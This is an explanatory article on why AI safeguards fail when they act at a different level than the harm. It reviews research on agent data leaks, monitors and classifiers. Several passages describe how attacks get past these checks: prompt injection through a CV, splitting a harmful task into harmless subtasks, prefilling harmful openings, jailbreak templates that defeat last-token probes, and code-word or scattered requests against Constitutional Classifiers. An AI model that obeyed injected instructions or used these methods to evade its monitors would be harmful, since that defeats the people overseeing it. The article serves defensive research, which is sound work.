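# When safety controls act at a different level than the failures they target

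## What it means for a safeguard and a failure to be at different levels

A safeguard is anything people put in place to keep an AI system from causing harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts technical safeguards into three groups: ways of building safer models, monitoring and control while a model is in use, and tools for watching the wider ecosystem after release. Every safeguard works on some unit. A word filter works on words, a content classifier on a message, a permission on one action, and a ban on an account. A harm also exists in some unit, which may differ from the safeguard's. A *level* is either of these units. A *level mismatch* arises when a safeguard works on one unit but people can recognise or prevent the harm only in another, so the harm can happen even when every check is correct.

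### A file and an email

An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop, acting through tools such as a file reader or an email program, reading the results and acting again. A company might let an agent read confidential files, which it needs to prepare reports, and also let it send email. A separate program checks each action before it takes effect. The rules allow both reading the files and sending email, so the agent could email a file's contents outside the company with every action passing the check.

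A sequence of actions can cause a failure without an attacker. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, which the task requires, reads customers' emails, which contain personal details, and saves the material to a working file. It then sends the summary through an external email service with the raw customer data still included. A check that judged each action separately would probably approve them all. In the paper's notation, safe(a<sub>t</sub> | context<sub>t</sub>) is true for every action a<sub>t</sub> given its immediate context, but the sequence as a whole breaks a safety rule.

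The problem is older than language models. Schneider's computer-security paper *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) uses almost the same case, a policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file. A machine with two states can enforce this policy. It starts in the "no file read" state, where it permits every action. Reading a file moves it to the "file read" state, where it rejects any send. Enforcing the policy therefore requires storing whether a file has been read, which a check that looks at each action in isolation can't do.

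Schneider's rule is crude because it also blocks a harmless note about lunch if the agent opened a file that morning. The company wants to stop only the flow of confidential information out, and Schneider shows that no mechanism that only watches a run can enforce exactly that. Whether information flowed from the file into the email depends on what the email would have contained if the file had been different, which is a fact about other possible runs. A mechanism that watches single runs therefore has to enforce a stricter rule, which blocks some harmless work too. For leaks, even the complete run is not quite the right unit, though it is far better than the single action.

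Recent advice to companies mostly concerns what an agent has permission to do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security teams to review capabilities alone and in combination, because "sensitive-data access paired with external send creates a disclosure path". Requiring approval before the agent sends an email helps, but the agent has still read the data, which may leave by another permitted route. Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) warned about combining private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned much the same combination into a design rule that an unsupervised agent should have at most two of the three within one session. An agent that reads only the company's own files and sends email has two, so it complies. Meta acknowledges that such an agent can still leak a file by mistake,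 because the rule addresses attackers who plant instructions and does not cover the agent's own errors.

### The levels in order of size

| Level | What it consists of | An ordinary safeguard | A harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A word or part of a word, the unit in which a model writes | A filter that blocks listed words | A slur in an answer |
| Message | One prompt, one answer or one tool call | A classifier that reads each answer | An answer that explains how to build a weapon |
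| Exchange | A user's input together with the model's response | A classifier that reads both at once | An answer in code words that only the question explains |
| Trajectory | All messages, actions and tool results in one run or conversation | A monitor that follows the run | The leak of the file |
| Group of agents | Several agents that exchange messages or work | Limits on which agents may instruct which | An error that one agent passes on and others amplify |
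| Set of accounts | Several users' accounts, or one user's many | Software that links accounts with related activity | A harmful project in which each account asks for a harmless part |
| Whole system | Models, tools, credentials, networks and the people in charge | Isolation from outside networks | An agent with a command line and an open connection reaches machines outside its task |

The ordering is a convenience, since the larger levels overlap. One account may run twenty agents, and one agent may serve a whole office. Attacks at any level can also unfold over different lengths of time. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts attacks partly by whether they play out within one call to the model, within one session or across sessions. A document that an agent retrieves today can corrupt its long-term memory and change what it does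 weeks later in unrelated work, and a monitor that starts afresh with every session will miss the connection.

A larger level can have risks and safeguards that the smaller levels within it lack. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, count collusion and cascading failures among the risks that can be absent when agents operate alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says agent safety still needs, among other things, sandboxing and ways of identifying agents, which are features of the whole system rather than of a model.

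### How the common safeguards and attacks work

Refusal training happens inside the model. The developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes the result as a boundary that depends on a prompt's apparent intent. This boundary is brittle. For example, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a neutrally worded question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge but refused a blunter request for the same information.

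For GPT-5, OpenAI moved the emphasis of safety training to the answer. The reward is *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* measures how helpful the answer is and *s*, between 0 and 1, measures how well it follows the safety policy. A plainly unsafe answer earns nothing, however helpful it is. Both scores are based on the prompt and the final answer, so the unit of training is a single exchange, and an answer that supplies one harmless part of a harmful project can still earn the full reward.

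Input and output classifiers are separate models that check the main model's prompts and answers. Anthropic's first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier for prompts and another for answers, and the answer classifier scored the text while the main model was still producing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which first reads the prompt alone, then reads the answer a batch of tokens at a time together with the prompt.

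An agent acts through tool calls, which are messages in which the model names a tool and gives its inputs, such as the address and text of an email. The surrounding software carries out the call and adds the result to the conversation, where the model reads it at its next step. Li and colleagues point out that this matters for safety because a filter can hold back a harmful sentence but can't undo an email already sent or a file already deleted.

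The same loop makes prompt injection possible, in which an agent reads instructions hidden in data and follows them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but the model receives everything as one stream of tokens and predicts what comes next, with no firm boundary between data and instructions. Databases once had a similar weakness, and programmers fixed it by enforcing such a boundary. David C doubts that anyone will be able to do the same for language models.

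In decomposition, the user hides a harmful goal by splitting the task into subtasks that each look harmless. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define it as a sequence of requests that together accomplish a harmful aim although no single request does. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) presents a benchmark of 253 such tasks, each split automatically into three to nine subtasks, six on average. To check that the subtasks look harmless, it uses three guard models, which are classifiers that label text safe or unsafe, and shows them neither the original task nor the neighbouring subtasks. This tests harmlessness at the level of the message, so passing it doesn't show whether the sequence as a whole is harmless.

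### What a monitor sees, when it judges and what it asks

A *monitor* is a separate system that reads what a model receives or does and flags or blocks harm. Pramod and colleagues describe any monitor by three choices. Its *view* is the part of the activity it can see when it judges, and its *cadence* is the points at which it judges. The third choice is the question it answers with a score, say from 1 for innocent to 10 for alarming. The monitor raises a flag the first time a score reaches a threshold the operator sets.

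The file and the email show why all three matter. A monitor that sees only the current action will allow the file read and then the email. If it sees the whole run so far and still judges before every action, it has the information it needs to stop the email. A monitor with the same view that judges only once, after the run ends, can detect the leak but not prevent it.

A model acting as judge has to be shown enough to answer the question it is given. *StepGuard* (2026) contains two sets of instructions for such a judge, one for single steps and one for trajectories. With the single-step instructions, the judge checks, among other things, whether an action exceeds the authorised scope or "materially advances a harmful workflow". With the trajectory instructions, it determines what the run was based on, whose intent it served, and what happened to data, money and accounts, and then identifies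 the first or main unsafe step. A judge that sees only one action can hardly tell whether it advances a workflow, so even the single-step question assumes that the judge sees more than the step.

### Recall, false-positive rate and AUC

*Recall* is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags wrongly. Dhodapkar and Pishori tested several monitors on 72 agent runs, of which their labels counted 38 as violations and 34 as safe. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

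| Monitor | Violations flagged (of 38) | Safe runs flagged (of 34) | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judging one step at a time | 20 | 13 | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| The same, shown the three latest actions | 22 | 16 | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Statistical model of accumulated risk | 36 | 4 | 94.7% | 11.8% |

When given three actions instead of one, the judge caught two more violations and raised three more false alarms, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The statistical model seems to perform far better. It tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed and the most powerful tool it has used, and estimates from past runs how likely a violation is within the next few steps.

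The table illustrates the measures well, but it is poor evidence that following the trajectory helped. The statistical model also takes the type of task as an input, and in this experiment the type almost determines whether a run ends in a violation. Across all 357 runs, all 100 communication tasks and 80 of the 100 data-handling tasks ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the 157 technical tasks. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, without looking at any actions, would have caught 180 of 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of 171 safe runs (12%), which is about as good as the monitor. The labels also come mostly from the same rules about files and tools that the monitor uses, and those rules cannot detect whether an email still contained the sensitive text.

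More than half of the test runs were violations, but misuse is rare in ordinary use. If 100 of 100,000 runs leaked data, a monitor with the rates in the last row would flag about 95 of those leaks and about 11,750 harmless runs, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. This is why Pramod and colleagues first cap the false-positive rate at 10% and then compare recall under that limit.

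Both rates change with the threshold. *AUC* (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Suppose three harmful runs score 9, 7 and 4, and two harmless runs score 5 and 2. The harmful run has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC in this form does not account for timing, so a monitor that recognises every leak just after the email is sent can still score a perfect 1.

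### The wrong level, or just a weak safeguard

A safeguard can fail because it is at the wrong level or because it works poorly at the right one. The test is whether the best possible judge could do better with the same information and the same opportunities to act. If some harmful cases look exactly like harmless ones even to that judge, better judgement will not help, and the safeguard is at the wrong level for those cases. If the judge could tell them apart in time, the safeguard is at the right level but weak.

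If a message check lets through an email that says it contains a confidential customer list, the check is weak. But no message check can tell whether an email saying that revenue was 4.2 million is a leak. The email is harmless if the agent found the figure in a press release and a leak if the figure came from a confidential file, yet the text is the same in both cases. The difference is in what the agent read earlier, and a message check examines only the email.

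The pyrotechnics question is a case of a weak safeguard. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same neutrally worded prompt that o3 had answered in full, and GPT-5 withheld the details. The two models differ in architecture, training data and overall ability as well as in safety training, but GPT-5 had no more context than o3 did.

A monitor can also perform poorly because it is asked the wrong question. In one comparison by Pramod and colleagues, a monitor read everything up to the current message and rated the intent of the tasks taken together. Its AUC on prompt injections was 0.52, close to chance. When it had the same text but scored only the agent's own messages, and was asked about the action in them, its AUC was 0.985. Someone who saw only the first result might well have concluded that the monitor needed more context.

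Some safeguards are both weak and at the wrong level. David C warns against blocking known phrases as a defence against prompt injection, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endlessly many ways. A longer list of phrases would catch more rewordings, but even a filter that recognised all of them would fail on some sentences because it doesn't check where they came from. For example, "forward this to accounts" is an ordinary request from the user but an attack in a stranger's email.

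## Safeguards that depend on particular tokens of an answer

### Lists of forbidden words

The simplest token-level safeguard is a list of forbidden words. A filter blocks any text that contains a word on the list. For slurs, this is close to the right level, because most of the harm is in the word itself.

A filter that uses a list of banned strings has only one rule, to block any text that contains at least one of them. Adding words to a blocked text can never unblock it, so the filter can't take account of context that makes a word harmless. If "kill" is on the list, the filter blocks a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process. The filter also ignores the relations between words that make up a plan, such as what happens first, who does it and what it is for. "Park the van by the east door and leave the engine running" could be part of a plan for a wedding or a robbery.

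An operator could add a whole plan to the list as one string, but the filter would catch only that exact wording. A plan with ten steps and five natural ways to phrase each step can be written in 5<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.8 million, ways. Listing single words works no better, because unsafe sentences consist largely of neutral words, as *ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) points out.

Language models can also overreact to single words. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested Google's open model Gemma-2-9B on XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that contain sensitive keywords. The model refused 14% of them. Unlike a word filter, the model reads the whole prompt, so it acts at the right level, but it is a weak safeguard because it uses the context badly.

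### Refusals that depend on how the answer begins

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that refusal training mostly changed the first few tokens of answers from the models of the time, even though the training used complete answers. They called this shallow safety alignment.

They compared two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with the base versions from which developers had made them, before any safety training. For 330 harmful requests they generated harmful answers with a jailbroken model, meaning one whose safety training someone had defeated. They then gave both versions of each model the request *x* and the first *k* − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, and compared the two predictions for token *k*. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

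D<sub>k</sub> = Σ<sub>v</sub> p<sub>trained</sub>(v | x, y<sub><k</sub>) · log [ p<sub>trained</sub>(v | x, y<sub><k</sub>) / p<sub>base</sub>(v | x, y<sub><k</sub>) ]

Here y<sub><k</sub> is the answer so far and *v* runs over every token the model could write next. The divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer had begun, the trained model continued it much as the base model would.

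In a second experiment, the Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made its answers begin with a stock refusal phrase, the figure fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had learned from ordinary writing that text starting with "I cannot" usually continues as a refusal, so safety training only has to make such an opening likely.

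The arithmetic is simple. The probability of a harmful answer *h* is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token:

P(h | x) = P(h<sub>1</sub> | x) × P(h<sub>>1</sub> | x, h<sub>1</sub>)

If training makes a model very unlikely to begin a harmful answer, a full harmful answer is also very unlikely, even if the model would always continue one it had begun. But some interfaces let users write the start of the model's answer, and the outcome then depends on whether the model continues it. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content for 42.1% of requests when its answer was started with five harmful tokens, and for 57.0% when it was started with forty.

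The safeguard acted on the opening of the answer, but the harm was in everything after it. The model already had the information needed to correct this, because it processes all the earlier tokens before it generates each new one and could stop at any point. Qi and colleagues therefore built 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on them together with ordinary instructions. Half the time the refusal came immediately, and otherwise it came after 1 to 100 harmful tokens. The table shows the share of harmful requests for which each attack succeeded.

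| Attack | Before the extra training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Five harmful tokens already in the answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forty harmful tokens already in the answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed settings for sampling the answer | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The new model was only slightly less helpful, with a win rate of 49.5% against a fixed reference model, compared with 51.8% for the original. It was still vulnerable to further training on harmful examples. Six steps of such training had raised the original model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

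### What work since 2024 confirmed and revised

Zhang and colleagues tested this remedy with much longer harmful openings. After 500 harmful tokens, Gemma-2-9B with the extra training refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the ordinary version almost never did. The training examples had contained at most 100 harmful tokens, so the remedy had moved the weak point further into the answer. Just fifty steps of training on harmless instructions largely undid the remedy, cutting the refusal rate after a 100-token opening from 90% to 10%.

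Zhang and colleagues' own solution uses a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input. A hidden state is a long list of numbers that the model computes at each token, and it depends on all the text up to that point. At intervals, their method inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the unfinished answer, applies the probe to the hidden state at that marker, and stops the answer if the probe flags it. After 500 harmful tokens, the probe flagged at least 99.7% of cases in every set, and it flagged only 0.4% of XSTest. Probes applied to the hidden state at the answer's latest token were consistently less accurate.

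The comparison somewhat favors the probe. A retrained model succeeded only if it produced a stock refusal phrase within the next 50 tokens, so changing the subject counted as a failure, whereas any flag from the probe counted as a success. But this difference in scoring is unlikely to explain a gap of about 40 points. The probe's main limitation is practical. It requires access to hidden states, and anyone running their own copy of the model can remove it.

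Better training can also extend safeguards to later tokens in the answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models. The measurements stop at position 128, so they don't show whether the effect would last for 500 tokens.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect's concentration at the start of an answer to how models learn. In ordinary training on example answers, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. If *p* is 0.1, the push is 0.9, and if *p* is 0.99, it is 0.01. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can already predict much of what follows, so training on the later tokens changes it little.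 In the paper's theorem *p* approaches 1 and the push vanishes, but in its measurements *p* levelled off at roughly a half, which leaves a substantial push. The mechanism therefore explains why training favours early tokens but not why it would ignore later ones. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive training signals from the whole answer.

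Lyu and colleagues also argue that depth is the wrong goal. They showed that a short harmful passage in the middle of a long refusal can make the rest of the answer harmful. A model that has learned to recover only from a bad opening has no particular protection against this, so they train models to recover from any position.

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so researchers can use them to test whether more tokens help. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open models with up to about 20 billion parameters. A probe on the hidden state of the first thinking token predicted whether the model would refuse, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. When they kept the first fifth of the thinking and let the model redo the rest, the outcome rarely changed. Turning thinking on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts,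 and no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports a different pattern, in which many poorly aligned reasoning models kept a strong refusal signal through their thinking and lost it in the last few tokens before the answer. The two results may be compatible, since one probe predicted the outcome and the other tracked an inclination to refuse, which a model can have without refusing. In both cases, writing more tokens did not make the model safe.

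The text a model writes before its answer can still affect safety if the model is trained to use it. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request and commit to a decision before answering. The effect of training spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision, so safety depends less on the first few words. But when the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match, so a short stretch of text still has a lot of influence.

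The choice of training method also involves trade-offs. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares three training methods on three base models. When trained on pairs of better and worse answers, Gemma-2-9B let through 3.4% of disguised harmful requests but refused 31.6% of harmless prompts. When trained on written-out safety reasoning, it refused 0.8% of harmless prompts but let through 38.6% of the disguised requests. No method both preserved general ability and produced refusals that were spread widely through the network and easy to correct with small edits.

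### A probe on the last token of the prompt

Probes can also check a request before the model writes anything, and Anthropic's deployed classifiers use probes too. A common design reads only the hidden state at the final token of the prompt, which takes little compute and can in principle reflect everything before it. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, examined what this design misses.

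Doda trained the probes on three open models using plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on new harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside jailbreak templates, which surround a request with role play or other misleading text. The harmless prompts came from XSTest. The last two columns show results for a *sequence model*, which reads the hidden states across the user's whole prompt.

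| Model | Plain harmful requests flagged | Same requests in templates | XSTest prompts flagged | Templates, sequence model | XSTest, sequence model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 23.0% | 98.1% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 32.5% | 97.0% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 36.0% | 97.0% | 6.0% |

Making the probe sixteen times wider barely helped on two models and made it worse on the third. Doda then ran the same probe at every token of the missed prompts. Doda found the original request word for word in 279 of them, and in every one the probe gave a high score at the request and a low score at the end. On Llama, the average score fell from 0.998 at the request to 0.174 at the end.

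The obvious fix, taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt, was useless because it flagged every XSTest prompt as well as every jailbreak. Taking the maximum gives a detector a chance of a false alarm at every token. If each token had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a 200-token prompt would trigger at least one 87% of the time. The probe was also trained only on final tokens, so there was little reason to trust its scores on other tokens.

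The sequence model uses the order of the hidden states instead. Doda compressed each state to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, which are statistical models of sequences that switch between a few unobserved conditions. One learned from harmful prompts and the other from harmless ones. The score for a prompt of length *T* is the difference in how well they explain it:

s = (1/T) · [ log p<sub>harm</sub>(z<sub>1:T</sub>) − log p<sub>benign</sub>(z<sub>1:T</sub>) ]

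Here z<sub>1:T</sub> is the sequence of compressed states. This detected 236 of the 250 jailbreaks the Llama probe had missed, 106 of 118 for Mistral and 310 of 328 for OLMo3. It also flagged fewer XSTest prompts than the original probe.

A different readout therefore seems to have solved a problem that more capacity and more tokens had not. But the evaluation includes no harmless requests inside the same jailbreak templates, so the sequence model might be detecting the template more than the request. If so, it would also flag a harmless question asked through role play. The final token may also have contained the information needed to catch the missed jailbreaks. They differed from harmless prompts at that token, mostly in directions the probe did not read, so a final-token probe trained on jailbreaks might also have caught them.

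Ri and colleagues found that in reasoning models, the model's upcoming decision is easiest to read near the end of the prompt. The last token may be a good place to predict what the model will do but a poor place to find out what the user asked for, because a template can make the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

### Judging an answer before it is finished

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. A moderator that waits for the complete answer either delays the display or lets the user read harmful text before the service removes it. Some products therefore run a moderator on the unfinished answer, even though it was trained only on complete ones.

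Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, measured what this costs. They trained classifiers based on Qwen2.5, a family of open models, on complete answers and then applied them after every token. They also built their own *Streaming Content Monitor*, trained to judge unfinished answers. Their results convert to these rates:

| Classifier | Recall | False-positive rate |
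|---|---|---|
| 1.5B parameters, complete answers | 98.3% | 1.9% |
| The same, unfinished answers | 98.7% | 20.8% |
| Streaming Content Monitor, 1.5B | 98.0% | 2.1% |
| 7B parameters, complete answers | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| The same, unfinished answers | 98.4% | 36.8% |
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7B | 97.2% | 2.3% |

The ordinary classifiers still caught the harmful answers but stopped a fifth to a third of the harmless ones. As with the maximum over a prompt, every extra judgement was another chance of a false alarm. This happened even though an answer was stopped only after several tokens had scored at or above a threshold θ. The researchers chose the best value for this minimum number of tokens, *k*, up to 10. The best *k* was 10 for both ordinary classifiers in the table and 4 for the Streaming Content Monitor.

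Training the monitor required labels for individual tokens, which the researchers supplied in FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts and answers. A language model first marked each sentence as harmful or harmless. In harmful sentences, nouns, verbs and adjectives then counted as harmful and all other words as harmless. This definition is crude, and it labels only about a third of the words in harmful answers as harmful. A second scorer, used only in training, judged the complete answer, and a penalty applied if it found the answer harmful but no single token scored as harmful. This penalty ties each token's score to whether the complete answer is harmful.

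The word labels contributed little. When Li, Sheng and colleagues instead marked every token of a harmful answer as harmful, the 1.5B monitor scored 95.4 on macro F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, down from 97.9 with the word labels. The ordinary classifier had scored 87.8 on unfinished answers. Most of the improvement came from the rest of the training, so different training solved the problem, at least on data like FineHarm.

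On average, the monitor stopped harmful answers after the user had already received 18% of their tokens. It may have been able to act this early partly because almost 99% of the harmful answers in FineHarm followed harmful prompts, and the monitor reads the prompt. After a harmful prompt, an opening that doesn't refuse is already strong evidence that the answer will be harmful, so the monitor may partly rely on the same first few words as shallow refusal training. Only 160 harmful answers followed harmless prompts, too few to show how well the monitor handles an answer that starts harmlessly and turns harmful later.

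Xuan and colleagues attach the classifier to the chat model, where it reads the hidden state at each token. This takes 0.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 48 to write the token. They first give each token its sentence's label, then adjust that label towards the class whose typical hidden state most resembles the token's. On 30 hand-labelled conversations, the classifier labelled 78% of tokens correctly. Labelling every token "unsafe" would have been correct 65% of the time, because the annotators had also marked everything after an unsafe token in a sentence as unsafe.

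The Streaming Content Monitor did much worse outside its own dataset, FineHarm. On ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the 7B version caught 43% of harmful cases and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless ones. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written hate speech and harmless text, it caught 69% and wrongly flagged 25%. Part of the drop is probably because both collections define harm somewhat differently from FineHarm. The monitor had learned to detect harm in unfinished answers, but only the kinds of harm in its training data.

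## Classifiers that read a question and its answer separately

A classifier may be unable to judge an answer without seeing the question, even if it reads the whole answer. For example, instructions for mixing "food flavourings" are harmless unless the question has made that phrase a code for something else. Anthropic first built classifiers that judged questions and answers separately, then replaced them with one that judges both together. It paid people to attack both versions, which provides some evidence of how much judging them together helps.

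### The 2025 design

In Anthropic's first *Constitutional Classifiers* paper, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to stop *universal jailbreaks*. A universal jailbreak is a single way of prompting that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field, here chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to block. They used a model without safety training to generate questions and answers of both kinds, then added translations, paraphrases and versions that used known jailbreak techniques. They trained two classifiers on this data.

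The input classifier could block a prompt before the model answered. The output classifier estimated at each token whether the complete answer would be harmful, and stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold. Because the output classifier never saw the question, the researchers also trained the input classifier to block prompts that tried to set up a code or otherwise make the answer unintelligible without the question.

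On a sample of prompts from a bounty programme, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both the input and output classifiers. That prototype was too strict to use because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A more lenient version, limited to chemical weapons, cut the success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

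Anthropic then put a guarded model online for a week in February 2025 and invited the public to attack it. Four participants got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's announcement lists replacing harmful keywords with innocent ones among the most successful strategies.

### Harm that neither half shows

Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that the separate classifiers handled badly. In one, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals food flavourings. In the other, the attacker scatters a harmful request through a long harmless text, such as computer code, and has the model piece it together.

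The disguised answer exposes a limit on any pair of separate classifiers. Such a pair allows an exchange only if the question *x* passes one test and the answer *y* passes another:

allow(x, y) = A(x) and B(y)

Consider two questions and two answers:

| | Answer: how to blend flavourings | Answer: a joke about flavourings |
|---|---|---|
| A baker's question | Harmless | Harmless |
| A question that makes "flavourings" a code word | Harmful | Harmless |

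Only one of the four exchanges is harmful. To block it, the two classifiers must reject either every question that sets up the code, including harmless word games, or every answer about blending flavourings, including the baker's. Making each classifier more accurate doesn't help, because together they still can't reject a combination of question and answer while accepting both parts. A classifier that reads the whole exchange can block the harmful one and allow the other three.

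The scattered request is a different problem because all of it is in the prompt. The model can reassemble it, so a good enough input classifier could too. The old input classifier was at the right level but too weak. Reading the answer still helps, because the model reassembles the request there, often in a form that resembles the ciphers the classifier has learned to block. Some disguises, such as standard text encodings, can also be read without the question, so an output classifier that misses them is weak rather than at the wrong level.

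Both kinds of attack tend to make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that combined scattering with disguise. The difference between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that weakens the model even less.

### One classifier for the whole exchange

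The January 2026 redesign began with the exchange classifier, which judges the answer in the context of the prompt. It needed no special training. Cunningham and colleagues found that their input classifier worked well when they gave it the answer too.

To compare the designs, the researchers offered rewards for universal jailbreaks covering eight weapons-related questions. Language models graded each answer against a list of key facts, and an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. A method that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. They set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

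Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old pair of classifiers (18.7 per million) and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier (8.8 per million). Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find, according to the testers' reports. The exchange classifier had one such vulnerability, which took 100 hours to find. It also cost 50% more to run than the old pair.

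### How much the comparison can show

The rate fell by about half, but the counts are small and the old design received three times as many queries. Suppose the two systems were equally vulnerable. Each of the 15 vulnerabilities would then have turned up in the exchange classifier with probability *p* = 226/921 = 0.245, giving 3.7 on average. The probability of two or fewer is:

P(X ≤ 2) = 0.755<sup>15</sup> + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755<sup>14</sup> + 105 × 0.245<sup>2</sup> × 0.755<sup>13</sup> ≈ 0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163 ≈ 0.25

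Two equally vulnerable systems would produce a split at least this favourable about a quarter of the time. The exact 95% confidence interval for the exchange classifier's true rate runs from a twentieth of the old rate to twice that rate. This interval is probably too narrow, because it treats queries as independent, and one tester may send thousands while refining a single idea. The 100-hour figure is one person's estimate for one attack.

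A larger sample would not have settled whether the wider view was responsible, because the classifier that read the answers also changed. The old design used a small internal model, while the new one used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, which needed more compute because it was larger. Sharma and colleagues had trained classifiers of five sizes and found that larger ones were consistently more robust, so a larger model might have caught more attacks even without seeing the question. The two systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. A clean test would have given the same Haiku classifier the answers with and without the questions.

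In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a test. They collected 41,944 answers from seven open models to about 6,000 prompts, trained five classifiers on prompts and answers together, and tested each classifier with and without the answers. One of them, based on the small language model DeBERTa, caught 61.0% of harmful cases from the prompt alone, and 46.5% of its flags were correct. When it also had the answer, it caught 75.5%, and 64.4% of its flags were correct. In a test set with 249 harmful cases, adding the answers let it catch about 36 more of them and raise about 70 fewer false alarms.

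A prompt alone doesn't determine how a model will respond. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful answer from at least one of the seven models, only 18 drew one from all seven. But the experiment probably understates what can be learned from prompts, since Mishra and colleagues didn't train a classifier on prompts alone. They also didn't test showing the answer without the question, which is how Anthropic's old output classifier worked. The case for letting an output classifier read the question therefore still rests more on the logic of code words than on measurement.

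### A cheap first stage

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to refuse. The small one's false alarms no longer become refusals by themselves, so it can afford to flag about 10% of traffic. It costs roughly a third as much to run as the larger one, so the cost of the cascade, relative to running the larger classifier on everything, is about:

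1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the first exchange classifier. Most of that saving came from the updated larger classifier rather than the cascade, since the updated classifier would have cut compute to a third by itself.

The second stage of a cascade can't catch a harmful exchange that the first stage doesn't pass on. So the cascade's recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the first stage passes on, multiplied by the share of those that the second stage flags. If the shares are 95% and 90%, the cascade catches 85.5% of harmful exchanges.

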